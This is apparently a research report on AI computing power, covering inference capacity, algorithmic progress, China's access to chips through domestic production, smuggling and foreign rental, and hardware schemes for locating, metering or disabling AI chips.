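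Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, measures this kind of work. It estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 more. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to all the chips sold so far. It estimated that capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

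A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains the difference. Nvidia's GB300 has about two and a half times the 8-bit speed of the older H200 but scores eight times as high on the index. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supplied half of the world's 8-bit compute and about 73% of its capacity for agentic work.

Real systems fall short of these figures. When Epoch AI checked the index against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output, because the index doesn't account for software quality. If the shortfall is similar for other chips, the growth rate could still be about right. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) also notes that agents' need for memory relative to arithmetic varies a lot with the task and the model. So a chip's score on one standard task may be a poor guide to its performance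 on another.

Measurements support the emphasis on memory. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the two racks on a large DeepSeek model. The GB300 costs 1.2 times as much per hour and has 1.5 times the arithmetic speed. Speed alone would therefore let it produce at most 1.25 times as much per dollar, but it produced up to 2.31 times as much. SemiAnalysis attributes the extra gain to the GB300's larger memory, which lets a rack split up the model's work in ways that don't fit on the older one. Operators can also move caches to ordinary memory or disks, as SemiAnalysis describes, but must then retrieve the data quickly each time an agent resumes.

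Growth in agentic capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, should score only about 2.2 times as high per chip as the GB300.

Demand for inference seems to be growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200s and GB300s could have generated about 6 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 with 25,000-token prompts, and that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. It estimates that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and grows about tenfold a year. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, demand would overtake capacity in five months to three years. The demand figures are rough. The range assumes that all software engineers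 who use AI daily use as much of it as staff at Apple or Meta, and the growth rate comes from token counts for Google and for all providers together. Epoch AI also doesn't know the size of the models serving current demand. A shortage would raise prices and push some users to smaller models before providers turned anyone away.

The effect of an international cap depends on the unit it uses. If governments had frozen the world's 8-bit compute in mid-2025 but let owners replace old chips with new ones, the mix of chips a year later would still have provided about 1.8 times as much capacity for agents (4.6 ÷ 2.6). A cap meant to limit how many agents the world can run would therefore have to count memory too, as the American rule of January 2026 partly does by limiting memory bandwidth.

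Memory is also becoming more important in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many long answers and learns from the best ones, so decoding makes up much of the training run.

### How fast algorithms improve

Laboratories can also get more from the chips they have by using more efficient algorithms. Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result, and the measured gain depends on which result they choose.

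Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that developers in 2019 needed 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model. This is an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year, which is the source of the common figure of three. Their 95% range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a gain of about fourfold a year.

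Much higher figures usually measure something other than the fall in compute needed for training. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance through inference has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware, smaller models and competition between sellers all lower that price, so it can fall much faster than training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, did about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But parameter count doesn't measure compute, and the benchmarks cover only part of what a model can do. Distillation from a larger model can also account for part of a small model's ability.

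The older estimates cover only how well a model predicts text after its first, large training run. They leave out the gains from later reinforcement learning and better data, which account for much of the recent improvement. Nobody has a good way to express those gains as a single multiple of compute, because they are large for mathematics and programming but small for many other tasks.

Part of the gain from better algorithms also appears only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues' work implied. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. These innovations, together with others from published papers, explained less than a 100-fold gain.

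They then trained models of different sizes and found that most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the amount of compute. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. If a new design needs a third of the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale, then at 10²⁴ FLOP it needs 192 times less:

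3 × 2⁶ = 192

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain at the frontier when they included such effects. For small models, the gain was less than 100-fold over 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

A developer with few chips may therefore benefit much less from new algorithms than is usually estimated. The earlier estimate that a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute runs about two years behind assumed that both gain threefold a year. If the rival gains less because of its smaller scale, the delay is longer. The finding depends heavily on one invention, though, and the next important one may work just as well on small models. It also doesn't apply to a developer that starts from a large model someone else has released.

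### Whether research itself is short of compute

If useful methods show their value only at large scale, researchers need large experiments to find them. Whether this is so matters to a wider dispute about what would happen if a laboratory gained far more researchers, for example AI agents, but no more chips. Some expect algorithms to improve much faster, while others expect the new researchers to spend most of their time waiting for chips.

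Economists describe this with a production function that combines research labour and compute. With equal weight on each, it is:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, output has a ceiling however many researchers there are. The table shows how much faster research would go with the same chips and more labour:

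| Elasticity (σ) | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | No limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. They used data from 2014 to 2024 to examine how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A large shift towards chips would suggest that one can easily replace the other. Their first model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which implies that a limited supply of chips would not put a ceiling on research progress.

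The second model gave an elasticity close to zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips. In the first model, compute is a laboratory's total, while in the second it is the number of experiments the laboratory could run near the size of the largest current AI models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a laboratory whose total compute grows fourfold a year can run a fifth fewer frontier-sized experiments each year.

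Which count is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run has fallen for years without any visible slowdown in algorithmic progress. He also expects a larger or more capable research staff to design better experiments and stop the bad ones sooner. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest instead that small experiments can mislead, because tests on small models would have badly underestimated the transformer. But researchers can sometimes spot an advantage like the transformer's by extending the trend from a series of small and medium-sized experiments, which costs far less than a frontier run.

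The existing data probably cannot settle this question. They cover only four laboratories over a decade, and the laboratories' staff, chips and model sizes all grew together, so it is hard to separate the effects. Nobody measures research output directly, and estimates of algorithmic progress disagree by a factor of two or more. The table also suggests that the elasticity is hard to estimate, because even a tenfold increase in labour produces fairly similar results across a wide range of elasticities. The differences become huge only with increases that no laboratory has yet tried. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

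A much larger increase in research labour may now be under way. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If algorithms also began to improve several times faster, that would be evidence that labour can replace compute. But the agents also run on chips, so some of the labour they add uses compute that could have gone to experiments. Usage figures also don't show how much of the agents' work is useful. A laboratory could learn more by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and different numbers of agents, then testing their best methods at the same large scale.

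## Whether China can get computing power by other routes

Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, but they can use chips made in China, buy smuggled ones, or rent or own chips in other countries. If these routes supplied enough computing power, export controls would achieve little.

### The balance of computing power

Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of new computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The American share was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that repeats Epoch AI's data. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip was a little over half as powerful as the world average.

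Most countries make no AI chips, so researchers can estimate those countries' stocks from customs records of chips and servers. For China, Epoch AI also counts domestic production. But a customs category that covers AI servers may also cover ordinary ones, and smuggled chips may never appear in the records. Even when the records show where a chip is going, they don't show who will rent it.

Estimates that try to cover every route are less certain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's total in 2026 at about 4.6 million H100e, including smuggled chips and about 1 million H100e in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, with about 65% of it still coming from American-designed chips.

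### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and it is far behind Nvidia in both quantity and speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, the same number that the Wall Street Journal has reported as Huawei's own expectation. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, the gap in computing power is wider:

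0.88 million H100e ÷ 23 million H100e ≈ 3.8%

Even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, add to the national total but compete with Huawei for the same memory.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends on finding memory for each chip:

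| Chip | Units, 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what is left in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis projects 100,000 in 2028. Even with that growth, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone.

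SMIC, the foundry that Huawei increasingly depends on for its processors, cannot buy EUV lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin. Epoch AI expects that ratio to hold through 2030. Large dies are also harder to make without defects on a less mature process. This is probably why Huawei made the dies of its new Ascend 950 much smaller than those of the 910C, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, compared with 77% for the 910C. It partly compensates by processing 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit speed.

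More Chinese memory will not close the gap by itself, because Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. It multiplies Nvidia's advantage in usable memory by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei looks stronger when output is measured by memory bandwidth, which matters most for serving AI agents. By that measure, its output from Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also links 384 chips into one fast system, compared with Nvidia's 72, and plans systems of 8,192. Bigger systems help with some kinds of inference, but only if Huawei's software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

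How much the gap matters depends on the purpose of the controls. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That is less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, so the United States would still be far ahead. But it is about as much computing power as the world had running at the end of 2025. The controls could therefore preserve an American lead into the 2030s and still fail to keep China from training models as capable as today's best.

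In the longer term, Huawei hopes to stack layers of processor circuits. According to Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says this could give Huawei the transistor density by 2031 that TSMC aims for in 2028. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip of this kind in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to start stacking its own, denser dies.

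For now, Huawei seems able to sell every chip it makes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that even 750,000 Ascend 950PRs would fall short of demand, and that the chip's price had risen by about 20%. This weakens the argument that Nvidia's sales in China take customers from Huawei. The longer-run effect is less clear. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia's share of AI chips in Chinese data centres fell by 34% in the first half of 2026 while Huawei's grew. Chinese chipmakers may invest more if they expect Nvidia to stay out.

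### Huawei's Horinger data centre and Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee. The estimate is based on satellite images, company disclosures and the amount of cooling equipment outside each building.

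At half of peak 8-bit speed, Horinger performs about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Repeating the largest known training run, for Grok 4, would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 72 days

Colossus 2 would need about five days. Huawei's less mature software would probably lower Horinger's real speed, but a run of three or four months would still be practical. The greater drawback is that Horinger could do little else during that time, while the owner of Colossus 2 could run many large experiments.

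Horinger also cost more per H100e than the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle (about $79,000, compared with $50,000), and its computing equipment uses more power (about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 1.6). Construction has been slower too. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023 and had only 19,000 H100e running by June 2025. By August 2026, the site still had less computing power than Colossus 1 had in September 2024. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

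### Smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives the best-known early estimate of chip smuggling into China, 140,000 chips in 2024. Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers by an assumed number of chips for each. Both numbers are uncertain, so 140,000 is the central estimate in a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares this with two later estimates that run to the end of 2025. Brackets show 90% ranges.

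| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2024–25 | H100e, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the figure above | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The central estimates are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of their method. Epoch AI also made a separate calculation, which totalled the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of the trade. Nobody has measured this share, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

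The central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares a similar number of smuggled chips with one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Smuggling on this scale could supply a leading Chinese developer, but would still leave China far behind the United States in total computing power.

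Two sets of allegations account for about nine-tenths of the computing power Epoch AI counted. In the larger case, American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro, and authorities arrested a company executive. The prosecutors allege that the employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI estimates contained roughly 141,000 H100e. They say most of the servers went to China but specify only $510 million worth that did. Most of the allegations Epoch AI counted were still unproven in court when it published its estimate in April 2026.

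The other American cases are much smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Cases linked to ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor involve about 1,600 H100s and 400 A100s. Convictions alone would therefore add up to a tiny total.

The second large set of allegations concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips would amount to about 111,000 H100e. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. However, Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips are in China. By November 2026, Megaspeed had reportedly bought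 at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the US Commerce and Justice Departments had confirmed a criminal investigation, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

Trade statistics provide a partly independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap could be innocent, because countries treat goods passing through from elsewhere differently. Some of it may also be chips that appear in the criminal cases.

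### Chips rented or owned abroad

Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries if the customer was not under sanctions and the use was not prohibited. Renting also had practical advantages over smuggling, since the chips came in large, professionally run clusters with support from the manufacturer.

ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which are large enough for frontier training, rented chips supplied a third of the computing power, or about 1.2 million H100e. That is roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

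These estimates have changed a lot. In April, ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third, and its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* still gave two-fifths in mid-November. The newer figure of a fifth came from a revised model. It is close to IFP's estimate that about 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100e are in foreign clouds. But if 1.2 million H100e are a fifth of the total, China has about 6 million, nearly a third more than IFP estimates.

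Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, account for about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants. From January to October 2026, data centres with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e, according to ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data. Huawei's entire output for the year is only slightly larger.

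Chinese companies also bought chips for data centres abroad through their own subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy AI chips* (2026) describes these purchases as legal, but the existing rules already required a licence for them. Chris McGuire, the former official who supports tighter controls, blames the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for not enforcing those rules. The volume is very uncertain because the estimate of hundreds of thousands comes from a single anonymous source, and the article alternates between chips and servers, which often hold eight chips each. Estimates of smuggling or remote access may include some of the same chips, so the estimates for different routes can't safely be added together.

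Chinese companies' demand for chips abroad was still growing when BIS tightened the rules. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

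ChinaTalk calculates how long the new rental rule would delay China in reaching a given level of frontier computing power. By the end of 2028, the delay would be a little over a month for every 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops. A six-month delay would therefore require the rule to stop about half of that rented computing power.

Whether China can get computing power by other routes depends heavily on enforcement. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company that has a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is ByteDance. If BIS interpreted the rule's exemption for recommender systems broadly, much of the capacity at those sites could be exempt. Chinese companies can also rent chips inside the United States, because the rule covers only data centres abroad.

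### How far behind Chinese models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Chinese models against American ones. In May 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

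How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on the task. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models on a major coding leaderboard. But *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found it significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber capabilities. A government worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the cyber assessment.

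A lag of six and a half months is shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, and that this alone would put China about 13 months behind. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms make it three times as effective, effective compute grows 15-fold a year:

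log 16 ÷ log 15 ≈ 1.02 years, or about 12 months

IFP attributes the shorter lag to distillation, which it thinks closes about half the gap. Other possible explanations include unusually good Chinese algorithms and more smuggled and rented chips than researchers have counted.

DeepSeek is the usual example of Chinese efficiency. In January 2025, it released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. The figure covers only the final training run of the underlying model, at assumed rental prices, and excludes the earlier research and experiments. IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that DeepSeek also used American chips, which it could buy legally because the controls came late. Its success shows how far a skilled team can get with a few thousand good chips, but is weaker evidence of what it could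 do without them.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that in January that year Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations that they would soon overtake the United States. Executives may have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, such as getting government support.

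Chinese companies' choices are better evidence. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, but could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The developers could only have rented those chips or obtained smuggled ones.

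Huawei's chips are more useful for inference than for training, and DeepSeek runs its V4 model on them. But training on Chinese chips may be improving. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is true, the R2 failure is already a poor guide to what Chinese hardware can do.

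### Why both sides claim the same record

Supporters of export controls say that China would have far more computing power, and a shorter lag, if it could buy chips freely. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that officials have approved 879,868 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, though approved chips are not necessarily delivered.

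Opponents of the controls reply that a 16-fold advantage in computing power has given the United States a lead of only about six months. They add that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and to buy from Huawei. Both sides' accounts fit the evidence, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done since 2022 with unrestricted access to American chips.

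The controls were also never as tight as the early rules suggested. Chinese companies stockpiled memory, and TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI firms, sometimes in violation of American rules, according to IFP. Supporters conclude that tighter controls would work better. Opponents can answer that any real policy will leak, so the controls should be judged with their leaks included. The November rule could provide a better test, because it targets a large and partly visible supply of chips from a known date. Even then, distillation could keep Chinese models only a short time behind in capability while Chinese companies struggled to serve many users.

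Lower spending is another possible cause of the gap. Goldman Sachs projected that five big American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, while four major Chinese ones would spend about $102 billion. That ratio, about 7.5 to 1, is almost the same as the ratio between the two countries' shares of new computing power since 2022. China may have less computing power because its companies spend less, in which case the controls have made little difference. Or its companies may spend less because they can't buy the chips they want.

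The application by ByteDance and Alibaba supports the second reading. At $20,000 each, 1.12 million H200s would cost more than $22 billion, over a fifth of the projected Chinese spending. But according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They might therefore not have matched American spending even if every chip had been for sale.

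## Whether chips can be located, metered or switched off

Smuggling works partly because officials rarely see a chip again after its sale. In 2025 the United States had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Sellers can also fool inspectors. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of servers already shipped to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors could also check a running chip's cryptographic identity, which is much harder to fake than a label.

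On-chip mechanisms extend this idea: a chip could report where it is or what it has computed, or stop working when its permission runs out. Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step scale. Software that locates a chip is rated "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no basic research. The "requires R&D" step, for plausible ideas without working prototypes, includes counting a chip's operations, hardware-enforced licences, off-switches and workload reports that would satisfy a regulator.

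### Locating a chip by signal delay

Recent Nvidia data-centre chips carry a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. To locate one, a trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and times the reply. Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way:

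0.005 seconds × 200,000 km per second = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server. A quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because routers and indirect cables also add delay.

This is precise enough for some borders. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a nearby server within a millisecond or so to rule out China. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are too easy to fake and often don't get through data-centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

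Developers have already demonstrated a basic version of location verification on H100s. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate more, with under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The top of that range is the price of only about 400 H100s. Avellar and Grunewald think such a scheme could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years.

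The signal delay shows where the key is, but the key may have been removed from the chip. Someone with the chip and a good laboratory might extract the key and put it on a decoy at the approved address. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, instead try to identify the chip by its physical irregularities. Their program makes the chip's processing units compete to read a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. The server changes the test conditions each time, so an old answer can't be reused.

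In a test on 24 H200s, the program matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip, and made no errors when it could use the better of two runs. Nobody yet knows whether it could tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart, or whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same as it ages. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, which is slow enough that a 1% variation, or 29 milliseconds, could hide a move of 2,900 km.

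Chips in a warehouse or on a ship can't respond to location checks, and smugglers usually divert chips on the way to a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Officials would have to treat a missing response as a warning, using a registry of where each chip should be and a deadline for its first response. Some chips that failed to respond would only be broken or in storage, so someone would still have to inspect the sites in person.

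Other checks can fill some of the gaps. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. If a buyer had diverted 10% of its chips, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip 88% of the time:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm they are still next to their neighbours. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together, though the check doesn't reveal where the systems are.

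None of these checks shows who is using a chip. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s in large clusters abroad, and those chips would pass every check.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Data-centre operators install it to monitor the condition and inventory of their chips, and it can estimate the chips' location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the location feature would come first to Blackwell chips, and that Nvidia was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Installation was optional, so a smuggler could choose not to install it.

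On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will also check customers' sites after delivery. By the date of the announcement, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, equal to about 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone.

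TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that doesn't comply. The company could refuse to sell that customer more chips, which would be a serious threat while chips are scarce.

Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet already uses similar tracking technology to protect its own TPUs against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

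### Allowances and off-switches

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps running. Offline licensing, which Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for installed chips, would stop it. The owner has to request a new licence from an authority before the chip uses up its allowance of operations, and the chip accepts the licence only if the authority's digital signature is genuine. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the request and the reply on a storage device. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already uses a similar idea, selling processors with features that customers can pay to unlock.

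The size of the allowance determines how much work a thief can do. At half of peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If someone stole 1,000 of them with 30 days left on their licences, they could perform:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than twice the training limit in the MIRI treaty. With one day left, they could reach less than a tenth of the limit. But with short allowances, a network failure or a slow official can also halt an honest owner's data centre.

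Licensing of this kind needs a reliable meter. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power, and RAND suggests adapting them. Ansari considers this the cheapest option but also the weakest, because Nvidia designed the counters to find faults and the chip's firmware can access them. Even an accurate meter shows only how much computation a chip has done, not whether it was for training or inference.

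Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would build the licence check into thousands of small "security blocks" spread across each new chip. Every block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its function is off.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority.
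3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the function stops again at zero.

The authority can switch off a chip by not renewing its licence, so it doesn't need to send an "off" command, which a chip in a shielded building might not receive. An attacker would also have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits next to them, then repeat this on each additional chip.

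Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of an H100, which has 80 billion, the share of the chip would be:

40,000 × 10,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

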